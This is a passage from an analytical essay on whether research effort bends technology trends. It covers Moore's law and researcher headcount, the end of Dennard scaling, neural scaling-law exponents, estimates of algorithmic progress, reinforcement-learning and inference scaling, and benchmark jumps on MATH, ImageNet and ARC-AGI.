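One reading of the 18-fold rise is that the work kept getting harder and only a growing workforce kept the line straight. The other is that researchers multiplied by 18 and the slope didn't move, so the slope doesn't depend on researchers. A small model fits both. Let $D$ be density, $R$ the number of researchers and $g$ the growth rate of density:

$$g = \alpha\,\frac{R^{\theta}}{D^{\beta}}.$$

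The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall pace. The exponent $\theta$ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the work gets harder as density rises. For $g$ to stay constant, these two effects must cancel, so $\theta$ times the growth rate of $R$ must equal $\beta$ times the growth rate of $D$. $R$ rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.7% a year, so $\beta$ has to be about $0.19\,\theta$, whatever the value of $\theta$. As with Sahal's learning curves, growing effort can produce a steady time trend.

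The different values of $\theta$ disagree a great deal about what would have happened if the industry had never grown beyond its 1971 workforce:

| Effect of researchers | Rise in density by 2014 with the 1971 workforce | When the actual trend reached that level |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta = 1$ | about 1,100-fold | 1991 |
| $\theta = 0.5$ | about 10,000-fold | 1998 |
| $\theta = 0$ | about 3 million-fold, as on the actual trend | 2014 |

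With $\theta = 0$, the industry would not have fallen behind without the extra people. With $\theta = 1$, it would have been 23 years behind by 2014 without them, even though each doubling takes only about 14% more research than the one before.

Few people would defend $\theta = 0$ literally. A more sensible version is that a small core of people makes the progress and everyone added later contributes little. Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, reports that some people at the conference held this view. He rejects it because a larger population should also produce more people as capable as those in the core. He prefers the explanation that the easy discoveries came first.

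But he is uneasy about where his argument leads. If we should expect constant progress from exponentially growing inputs, he asks, should the scientists at Intel "give up and let the Gods Of Straight Lines do the work"? He says he doesn't know. He wonders whether studying the lines might be part of what keeps them going, and mentions a model made of a thousand coin flips a year, which roughly amounts to averaging many small contributions.

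His evidence doesn't support giving up. He points out that if growth had scaled with the number of researchers since 1930, the American economy would now be growing by about 50% a year. That is a good argument against $\beta$ being zero and $\theta$ being one at the same time. But it doesn't show that $\theta$ is zero, because growth rates would also be ordinary if researchers mattered and the work got harder.

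The trend may also have partly driven the effort. Yudkowsky (2013) suggests in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations for Moore's law, while the underlying difficulty rose unevenly. A thermostat works in a similar way. On a cold night, the heating burns more gas and the room stays at 20 degrees, but without the heating the room would get colder. If chip companies hired as many people as the next generation of chips required, we would see steady progress and an 18-fold rise in researchers even if every one of those researchers was necessary.

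As with wartime production, cases where effort changed for outside reasons are the ones that could distinguish between the readings. The Japanese programme is one, though Japan chose memory chips because it expected to do well there. Companies that stopped developing new processes are another. GlobalFoundries, a large contract manufacturer, stopped work on its 7-nanometre process in 2018 because of the cost, and its most advanced process still belongs to the generation it had then. Density didn't improve by itself at GlobalFoundries, but other companies' effort was enough to keep the worldwide trend going.

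Spending is a crude measure of effort, too. In the late 2010s Intel spent several times as much on research as TSMC and still lost its manufacturing lead, after years of delays to its 10-nanometre process. The comparison is unfair to Intel, because its budget also paid for designing chips, which TSMC doesn't do, but more money clearly didn't guarantee faster progress. The most useful evidence would be spending on the same manufacturing problem at several companies, before and after budget changes unrelated to technical trouble. Much of that data is confidential. From what is public, I think $\theta$ is well above zero, but there is very little evidence of how far above.

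### Moore's law as a return on labour

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, uses Moore's law to argue about what would happen if computers did the research. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why Kurzweil's chart showed Moore's law continuing at the same pace after a $1,000 computer had become as powerful as a billion human brains. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the law going.

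Yudkowsky argues that the speed of chip progress should be "a function of the engineers", not of how many years have passed, so faster engineers should mean a faster Moore's law. He gives a deliberately naive calculation. Suppose human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, and then the researchers themselves start running on computers. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after that takes nine, then four and a half, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months.

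He doesn't believe the number, and he accepts that physical limits would intervene. But he does take from it the qualitative prediction that the new trend would be faster than the old one. He also notes that Intel's investment in research and factories had grown exponentially, but computing power had grown even faster, so the returns on that investment were good.

The model from the last section shows how much his argument depends on $\theta$. Suppose researchers' speed rises in proportion to density and their number stays fixed. With $\theta = 1$ and a two-year doubling, growth becomes infinite after about 3.6 years, compared with 2.9 if the work never got harder. The falling productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured therefore causes only a short delay. With $\theta = 0.5$ it takes about seven years, and with $\theta = 0$ growth doesn't speed up at all. These numbers are only illustrative,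 since the model ignores the years it takes to build a factory, and we can't determine from the historical record which row of the table is right.

### A trend that effort didn't save

Clock speed is a problem for the view that enough effort can keep any trend steady. A 1990 Intel processor ran at 33 megahertz, and by late 2004 the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, so clock speed doubled about every two years for 14 years. At the same pace, processors would have passed 3,000 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest desktop chips that year reached about 6 gigahertz.

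The earlier increase relied on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. Moore had noticed part of it in 1965, when he wrote that smaller components could run faster for the same power per unit area. The power a transistor uses when switching is proportional to

$$C\,V^2 f,$$

where $C$ is its capacitance, $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock speed. Shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4, and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance falls 1.4-fold, the square of the voltage halves, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses half the power, and twice as many fit in the same area, so the chip gets faster without getting hotter.

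The rule stopped working when engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor needs some minimum voltage to switch on, and lowering that threshold lets more current leak through when it is off. At room temperature, an ideal transistor leaks ten times as much for every 60 millivolts taken off the threshold. The thermal energy of the electrons sets that figure, so better manufacturing can approach it but not improve on it in an ordinary transistor. By the mid-2000s supply voltages had stopped falling, at about one volt. Shrinking transistors and raising the clock speed as before would then have doubled the heat per square millimetre with every generation.

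Clock speeds fell behind the trend even though the industry had a target and was trying to meet it. Its 2001 roadmap had clock speeds passing 10 gigahertz around 2010. Intel cancelled its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004, while the industry's research spending kept growing. Yudkowsky dates the breakdown of the serial-speed trend to the same year, and notes that the original law about transistors stayed on track.

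Engineers began using the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip, but this speeds up only work that can run in parallel. If 90% of a program can run in parallel, 16 cores make it about 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Engineers also built specialised chips for graphics and later for AI, where most of the work is parallel.

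The change of direction greatly improved chips for AI. In 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that the performance of a single Nvidia chip at running AI models had risen about 1,000-fold in ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to using shorter numbers, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2 to skipping some of the zeros in a calculation, and 2.5 to better manufacturing. These are a vendor's figures for peak performance, and numbers can be shortened only so many times. Still, although research effort couldn't keep clock speed rising, it did improve the kind of performance many customers wanted. Forecasters who ask what happens when spending on AI chips levels off therefore need a trend in price-performance, and would be misled by a chart of clock speed or density.

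### Density, memory and cost in 2025 and 2026

Transistor density is still rising, but much more slowly than a doubling every two years. TSMC began mass production of its 5-nanometre process in 2020 and its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. (These names no longer describe the size of anything on the chip.) By TSMC's own figures for a typical mix of circuits, density rose about 1.3-fold from the 5-nanometre process to the main 3-nanometre one, and about 1.15-fold from there to the 2-nanometre process. That is a rise of roughly 1.5-fold in five and a half years, compared with nearly sevenfold if density had doubled every two years.

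The number of transistors in a product can grow faster than this because companies use more silicon. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Its 2024 successor has 208 billion, but it consists of two large chips joined together, each with only 1.3 times as many transistors as the H100.

Memory cells are a large part of the slowdown. Processors keep the data they need most often in SRAM, a fast memory that uses six transistors per bit and takes up much of the chip. Logic circuits shrank between TSMC's 5-nanometre process and its main 3-nanometre process, but the smallest SRAM cell stayed at 0.021 square micrometres. The 2-nanometre process, with its gate-all-around transistors, improved SRAM density again, by roughly a tenth.

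Cost per transistor, the quantity Moore started from, may have stopped falling first. In 2023 Milind Shah of Google presented an analysis in which the cost of a given number of transistors had been roughly flat since the 28-nanometre generation of the early 2010s. Manufacturers keep their costs secret, so such estimates are uncertain. But lowering the cost has become harder. If a new process fits 15% more transistors on a wafer, each transistor gets more expensive when the wafer's cost rises by more than 15%, and each new generation needs more processing steps and costlier machines.

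The IEEE, an engineering association, took over the roadmap work in 2016. In its editions from the early 2020s, it expected ordinary shrinking to level off around 2028 and later gains to come from stacking transistors and chips on top of one another. Flash memory makers had already largely switched from shrinking cells to stacking them in the mid-2010s, and by 2025 they were selling chips with more than 300 layers.

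## Can research change a neural scaling law?

Chipmakers kept increasing transistor density by replacing one design with another. In machine learning, however, there is evidence that better designs don't change how steeply performance improves with scale. That evidence is probably the best technical support for the claim that research makes no difference.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on larger and larger slices of each dataset. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time. In every area, once there was enough data to learn from, error fell as a power of the amount of data.

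Hestness and colleagues then compared different models on the same task. For predicting words, they used LSTMs (networks that read text in order and carry a memory forward) with two or four layers, and another recurrent network with a quite different structure. Their exponents were all within about 1% of 0.0656. Two very different speech models shared an exponent of 0.299. For predicting characters, the researchers changed the optimiser. The exponent was 0.0936 with plain gradient descent and 0.0954 with Adam, a more sophisticated method. Adam mostly lowered the whole curve, by about 5%. The researchers wrote that they had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent".

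These measurements were precise enough to detect a meaningful change, such as a 20% rise in the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06. But they covered a fairly narrow set of models. All the language and speech models were recurrent networks, not transformers, the architecture that Google researchers introduced the same year and that most large language models now use. The exponents also describe returns to data, not compute. And each comparison kept the dataset fixed, although Hestness and colleagues suggested that filtering the data might beat the power law.

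### What a lower curve is worth

Research would be valuable even if it could only lower the curve. On the character-prediction curve, Adam reduces error by 5%, which would otherwise take about 1.7 times as much data.

The same arithmetic applies to compute. With an exponent of 0.05, a method that cuts compute requirements by a factor of three lowers the excess loss by only about 5%, which is hard to see on a chart. But a laboratory without the method would need three times as much compute to reach the same loss.

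The advantage of a steeper curve grows as a laboratory scales up. Suppose two recipes start level, one with an exponent of 0.05 and the other with 0.06. After a tenfold increase in compute, the first recipe would need about 1.6 times as much compute as the second to match its performance. After a thousandfold increase it would need about 4 times as much, and after a millionfold increase about 16 times as much. So a change in the exponent can also look unimpressive at first.

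The figure of 0.05 is on the low side because it comes from fits that didn't subtract the floor. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured 0.093 in their own experiments and cited 0.154 from DeepMind's 2022 work. Halving the excess loss takes about 1,700 times the compute with an exponent of 0.093 and about 90 times with 0.154, instead of a million times. A threefold saving in compute removes 10% of the excess loss with the first exponent and 16% with the second.

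*Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives a recent example of a lower curve. It tests Canon layers, small additions to a transformer that mix information between neighbouring words. An 8-billion-parameter model with these layers needed about 30% less training text to match an ordinary one's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The saving showed no sign of shrinking across three model sizes, though that is too few to establish a scaling law.

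### Cases where the curve changed

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared transformers with LSTMs. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaplan's team found that transformers gained more from additional parameters because they used long contexts better.

Gundlach and colleagues repeated the comparison with compute on the horizontal axis, using small models of 1.6 to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When they extended the two lines to the training budgets of 2017, they found that an LSTM would need about 77 times as much. So this change of architecture made the curve steeper as well as lower, an effect Hestness and colleagues could not have found by comparing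 recurrent networks with one another.

The size of the gap at larger budgets is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that estimates of it extend the LSTM line about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues point out that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

Kaplan's group also advised putting most of a growing compute budget into larger models and relatively little into more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the disagreement to the earlier study's small models, its incomplete parameter count and the way its training runs started.

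A laboratory that followed the old advice would have moved further from the best balance with each larger model, so the benefit of the correction grows with scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the correction cut the compute needed by a factor of two to four for the largest models of the time. The 2020 curve was smooth and reliable, but that didn't show that a better curve was available for the same compute.

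Selecting training data more carefully might also change the curve. In 2022 Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed that, in theory, discarding the examples a model would learn least from can make error fall exponentially with the size of the dataset instead of as a power law. This requires a good way to rank the examples, and gains in language modelling have been more modest. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency, although its creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text many times, which eventually stops helping.

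In a newer case, Chen and colleagues added blocks of layers to a transformer partway through training. At $10^{20}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual unit of training compute), the growing model needed 1.55 times less compute than a standard one. The advantage was 1.8-fold at about $10^{21}$ FLOP, and they project 2.7-fold at $10^{25}$. This growing advantage corresponds to an exponent only about 5% higher. They tested the fitted curve with a run eight times larger than any used to fit it, and the result matched their prediction. They also report that a 7.4-billion-parameter model matched a version of GPT-3 with 20 times less compute, but that saving mostly reflects other improvements since 2020.

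Chen and colleagues think earlier researchers missed such effects because they did not find the best settings for each architecture at each scale. In any test of whether the exponent can change, a new method's curve may look flat because researchers tuned it less well than the standard method.

Liu and Gore, by contrast, propose mechanisms that would keep the exponents fixed. On their account, loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time because of the function models use to turn scores into probabilities. Loss also falls in inverse proportion to a model's width and to its depth, and together these relationships give a compute exponent of about one sixth. Depth helps slowly because layers do similar work and average out one another's errors. In a simple network whose layers acted as successive steps of one process, loss fell much faster, in inverse proportion to the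 cube of depth. Chen and colleagues credit their gain to making more of the layers useful, so the two positions may be compatible if growing a model changes the conditions that Liu and Gore assume.

The evidence that optimisers can change the exponent is less convincing. In their regression experiments, Ramani and Jain found an exponent of 0.31 with an advanced optimiser and 0.12 with plain gradient descent, but Gundlach and colleagues found no such difference between Adam and plain gradient descent in small transformers. Changes in the exponent are easier to find outside ordinary language modelling. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites models of the forces between atoms, whose exponents changed when researchers built the relevant physical symmetries into the network.

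Hestness and colleagues thought that parallel curves would let researchers test architectures on small datasets with little compute, since the best architecture at small scale would also be the best at large scale. But if curves can cross, some valuable ideas will look mediocre or even harmful in small tests, and finding them will take enough compute for larger tests as well as researchers.

### How fast algorithms improve

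To estimate the overall effect of research on language models, Ho and colleagues collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law in which both model size and data become more effective every year. For a model with $N$ parameters published in year $Y$, the effective size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{a(Y-Y_0)},$$

where $Y_0$ is a reference year and $a$ is the rate of improvement. They treated data in the same way. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

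If this rate held from 2014 to 2023, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient, while training compute grew about a millionfold. No two models in the data directly showed even a 10,000-fold gain. The formula also uses the calendar year as a stand-in for research, so $a$ includes anything else that improved over time, such as data. Compute and algorithmic efficiency rose together over the period, so their effects are hard to separate, as with production and time in the learning-curve studies. Epoch AI reports an objection by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, because the method assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date.

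Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They took a small transformer and replaced one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the method for tracking word order, with an older version. Most of the newer components gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped. The separate estimates multiplied to a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

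They attribute most of the missing gain to changes that help more at larger scale. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, their measurements imply a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early transformers, 3.7-fold from correcting the balance between model size and training data, and 2.6-fold from the other changes they counted. The total is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold, less than ten years of Moore's law would deliver.

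The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which algorithm is used for comparison. If a laboratory trained the same kind of transformer every year with more compute, its algorithms would seem to become about 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. They would show no improvement over an ordinary transformer. A steady record of algorithmic progress could thus partly reflect growing compute budgets and a few old ideas.

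The argument that effort makes no difference is partly right here. Much of the work done in a typical year after 2017 may have added little to efficiency, at least in the kinds of research Gundlach and colleagues measured. But the work as a whole mattered a great deal, because the larger budgets would have bought far less without the few ideas that did improve efficiency.

Better data may account for much of the remaining progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that laboratories gained more by replacing raw web text with carefully processed and synthetic text than by adopting new algorithms. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested a version of this claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose one public dataset and one public model recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using combinations of dataset and recipe.

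At $10^{19}$ FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and switching from the oldest model recipe to the newest, 3.7 times as much. Multiplying these gains gives 44, but the newest data and recipe together improved efficiency only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. As in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the separate gains can't be multiplied to get the combined gain.

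Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have more room for low-quality text. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure of much model research, because its main benefit was to keep very large training runs from breaking down. Most of their datasets are selected from the same collection of web pages, which limits the gains from better selection.

Estimates of yearly progress vary with what people measure:

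| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | about 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to 2023 budgets | about 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks at $10^{19}$ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | about 10-fold (2 to 50) |

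*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes another estimate from the falling cost of running open models at a fixed score on a hard science test. After allowing for cheaper hardware, it finds a 3.22-fold gain a year, close to the figure from Ho and colleagues, and treats this agreement as a reason to pool the estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is sceptical of such agreement, arguing that figures for training and for running models have different causes. It attributes the fall in running costs mostly to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one.

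Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best scores that models reached with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to older models also described newer ones well, but in mathematics the best scores kept rising. If every task had benefited from severalfold yearly gains, the older curves should soon have become too low. Perhaps laboratories concentrated their improvements on particular skills, including mathematics.

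### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Curves for pre-training leave out two newer ways of using compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training rewards it for correct answers. Developers can also use more compute at inference, when someone runs the finished model, by letting it work on a problem for longer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to models that reason in this way had the same effect as using about ten times more pre-training compute. Someone extending the pre-training curve would not have predicted that gain.

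Each of these inputs has its own curve. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord compared them using charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. On a difficult mathematics contest for school students, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the second slope is half as steep, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The chart for o3 fits this reasonably well, showing a rise from 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more.

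Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies had been spending so little on it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in that spending raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. But once a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that these cheap gains were nearly over. Scaling up inference has a different drawback, because the company pays more every time somebody uses the model.

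Ord's comparison relies heavily on one type of test. OpenAI also removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so he could read off ratios but not amounts. The slopes reflect the training methods of 2024 and 2025, so using them to forecast later progress assumes that nobody finds a much better way to do reinforcement learning.

### Why progress continues along a shallow curve

Ord also wrote *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay Forethought published in January 2025. The paradox is that AI progress looks impressive over time but poor relative to the resources used. He attributes this to how much room laboratories had to increase their spending. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and the possible rewards seemed large enough to justify the cost.

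Ord uses estimates that training compute grew fourfold each year while better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three. Together, these multiply effective compute by 12 each year, so with a scaling exponent of 0.05, loss falls by about 12% a year. Loss would fall by about 7% a year if algorithms stopped improving, and by about 5% if compute stopped growing. In all three cases, loss plotted on a logarithmic scale against the date forms a straight line.

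Ord also argues that algorithmic gains lower only the constant in the scaling law, so the underlying scaling stays as poor as before. That fits Adam and most of the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, but probably not the move from LSTMs to transformers. Ord thinks someone might discover a way of learning with much better returns, since people learn from far less data than language models do.

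The engineer Chien-Ping Lu has worked out how a scaling law becomes a time trend. Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, assumes that a laboratory has a fixed supply of electrical power, and that the calculation it gets from each unit of energy doubles $\gamma$ times a year. With $t$ in years and a scaling exponent of $\kappa$, loss relative to its starting value is

$$R(t) = \left(1 + \frac{2^{\gamma t}-1}{\gamma \ln 2}\right)^{-\kappa}.$$

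Lu sets $\kappa$ at 0.048 and calculates how long it would take to reduce loss by 32%. With no gains in efficiency, the laboratory needs either about 3,000 times its original capacity or about 3,000 years. The time falls to about 20 years if efficiency doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, and to about six years if it doubles every six months.

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, distinguishes the calculations that a model's design calls for from the energy it takes to carry them out. The scaling law concerns only the calculations. Engineers can reduce the energy needed with better chips, numbers stored in fewer bits, models that use only some of their parts at a time, and software that keeps the chips busy. So the law can stay the same for years while their work determines how fast a laboratory moves along it.

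Lu's claim that continued scaling *requires* these doublings depends on the supply of power being fixed. If a laboratory's compute grows fourfold a year, it reaches 3,000 times the original amount in under six years. Some of that growth comes from more efficient chips, but some comes from buying more chips, which can replace efficiency gains for as long as the money and electricity last. Also, $\gamma$ is a constant in the equation. We can use the equation to calculate how much progress would slow if the doublings stopped, but not how many engineers each doubling takes.

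## Which benchmark trends were changed by new methods?

Anyone who extends a scaling law to forecast a benchmark score assumes that the method will stay the same. Sometimes somebody has changed the method within a year or two after such a forecast was published.

### MATH

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, each with one final answer that a program can check. The language models it tested got between 3.0% and 6.9% right. On a sample of 20 problems, a computer science PhD student who didn't much like mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

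Bigger models did only slightly better on the MATH benchmark. A version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, and one 15 times larger scored 6.9%, a gain of about 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, to about $10^{35}$ parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the same figure, called it impractical, and concluded that the field would need new algorithms.

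The forecast applied only if nobody found a better method, and the forecasters already had evidence that better methods existed. In their experiments, a 0.1-billion-parameter model that was first trained on a large collection of exercises did about as well as a model 130 times larger without that training.

The next year a Google team passed 40% with Minerva. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) took PaLM, a general language model, and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages that contained mathematics. Minerva wrote out its solutions step by step. The team also had it solve each problem many times and took the most common final answer. This majority voting helps because wrong solutions tend to reach different answers, while correct ones reach the same answer.

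| Parameters | PaLM | After mathematical training | With majority voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

*Accuracy on MATH, as Lewkowycz and colleagues reported it.*

Making PaLM about 60 times larger added 7 points to its score on the MATH benchmark. Training the smallest model on mathematical text added 13 points, which put it ahead of the largest version of PaLM. The 62-billion-parameter model trained this way passed 40% with about $10^{24}$ times fewer parameters than the earlier trend implied it would need.

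The mathematical training also took little compute. For the largest model, it used 26 billion tokens (pieces of words), roughly 3% of the text that Google had already used to train PaLM. But part of the last step came from extra compute, because majority voting required the largest model to solve every problem 64 times and the smaller ones 256 times.

Scale still mattered, because the new methods worked better in bigger models. Mathematical training added 25 points to the largest model's score, about twice what it added to the smallest model's. Hendrycks and colleagues had also tried step-by-step solutions, but their model's score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, perhaps because early mistakes led to errors in the rest of the solution. Not all of the progress came from models specialized in mathematics. OpenAI's general-purpose davinci-002 scored 19.1% in the Google team's tests, nearly three times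 the best score of 2021.

The estimate of $10^{35}$ parameters was unreliable even as a forecast of scaling alone. The newer PaLM models gained about 4 points for each tenfold increase in size, and the same calculation with that slope gives roughly $10^{19}$ parameters, which is 16 orders of magnitude lower but still tens of millions of times the size of PaLM. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that the field needed more than scale, but their number was a very poor guide to how long a solution would take. Minerva also scored far higher on MATH than forecasters in a tournament had expected.

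In 2023 OpenAI published 800,000 human judgements on individual steps of solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark, and used them to train a model that picked the best of many attempts. This raised accuracy to about 78% on a 500-problem subset. By early 2025 several reasoning models scored around 97% on the same subset. MATH is now saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best systems, and developers have mostly moved to harder tests. The problems and their solutions are public, so later models may have seen some of them in training.

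### AlexNet and R-CNN

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted images into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label is not among a program's five guesses.

The lowest error rate in the ImageNet image recognition competition was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got 16.4%, and *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that it finished about ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. AlexNet was the only deep learning entry that year, but by 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning.

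AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet was worth three to six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on how one transforms the error. That rate is based on only two contests, so the estimate is weak. The later results are more informative, and they suggest that AlexNet started a faster trend as well as producing a jump. The best error fell by 9% in 2011, by 36% in 2012, and by about 36% a year for the next two years, reaching 6.7% in 2014. The categories changed in the early years, but Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, considered the results comparable because the size of the task stayed the same.

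According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate in the ImageNet classification contest fell to 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% of a trained human. It reached 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired this part of the contest. More compute doesn't fully explain the later gains. The 2015 winner, ResNet, added connections that let signals skip layers, which made very deep networks trainable. Its 152-layer version needed fewer calculations per image than VGG, a leading network from the year before.

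Andrej Karpathy argues in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* that AlexNet's creators deserve only a small part of the credit. A researcher from 1989 would have recognised both the architecture and the training algorithm. He attributes the change since then to thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, wrote the software for programming graphics processors, and built the search engine and crowdsourcing service that ImageNet's creators used to collect and check labels. AlexNet's creators did the "final assembly". Karpathy can't think of any single thing that could have made AlexNet happen ten years earlier, apart from supporting the organisations that build such infrastructure.

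Karpathy is probably right that nobody could have built AlexNet in the mid-1990s. But every team in the 2012 contest had the same training images, and most could have obtained the hardware, since AlexNet's creators trained it on two gaming graphics cards in about a week. The other teams still got at least a quarter of the images wrong. Extra data doesn't explain the gap either, because it lowered AlexNet's error by only about one point, to the better-known 15.3%, when its creators added networks trained on a larger set of ImageNet photographs.

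Infrastructure can explain why the result became possible around 2012, but not why one team got it and the others didn't. Karpathy's account gives some support to the view that much of the progress on any particular problem comes from general progress. But as with solar panels, people in other industries had to produce much of that general progress.

At the 2012 contest's workshop, researchers argued about whether AlexNet's success would carry over to object detection, where a program has to find each object in a photograph and draw a box around it. The standard test was PASCAL VOC, scored by mean average precision, which is higher when a program finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes slow progress from 2010 to 2012, when people mostly combined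 existing systems or tried minor variants of them. Someone who extended that trend would have expected a few more points over the following years.

Girshick and colleagues instead used a neural network to examine about 2,000 candidate regions in each image. Their system, R-CNN, scored 53.7% on the 2010 version of the test, compared with 40.4% for the previous leader. A system that chose regions the same way but used hand-designed features had scored 35.1%.

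PASCAL VOC had too few images to train such a network, so the team first trained it on ImageNet's labeled images, which other people had collected for a different task. On the 2007 version of the test, R-CNN scored 46.2% with this training alone, compared with 33.7% for a leading older method. Further training on PASCAL images raised the score to 54.2%, and a correction for badly placed boxes raised it to 58.5%. A deeper network then reached 66.0%, but took about seven times as long to run.

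Other groups also had neural networks and ImageNet but did worse. One group used a network to predict the boxes directly and scored 30.5% on the 2007 test, less than the older method. In ImageNet's own detection contest in 2013, most of the entries used neural networks, but R-CNN scored 31.4% and the next best system scored 24.3%. The plateau ended because of the network, the data, and work on how to apply the network to detection.

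### ARC-AGI

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet, then at Google, published the first version in 2019 and designed it so that memorised knowledge would be little help. According to ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the test, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, despite a very large increase in training compute. Chollet concluded that scaling up language models would not solve the puzzles, and in 2024 he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered over a million dollars in prizes to encourage new ideas.

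In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. It scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Several things had changed at once: OpenAI had trained the model to reason, let it make many attempts at each puzzle, trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles, and spent a lot of money running it.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 helps separate these causes. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had not trained this version on ARC-AGI puzzles. This version also used less compute than the preview, but still scored 53% at its medium setting. Reasoning training, and the longer reasoning it allows, therefore probably account for most of the rise from 5%. The rest of the rise is harder to attribute, because the two versions were different models and ARC Prize never tested a version of the preview that had not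 been trained on public puzzles.

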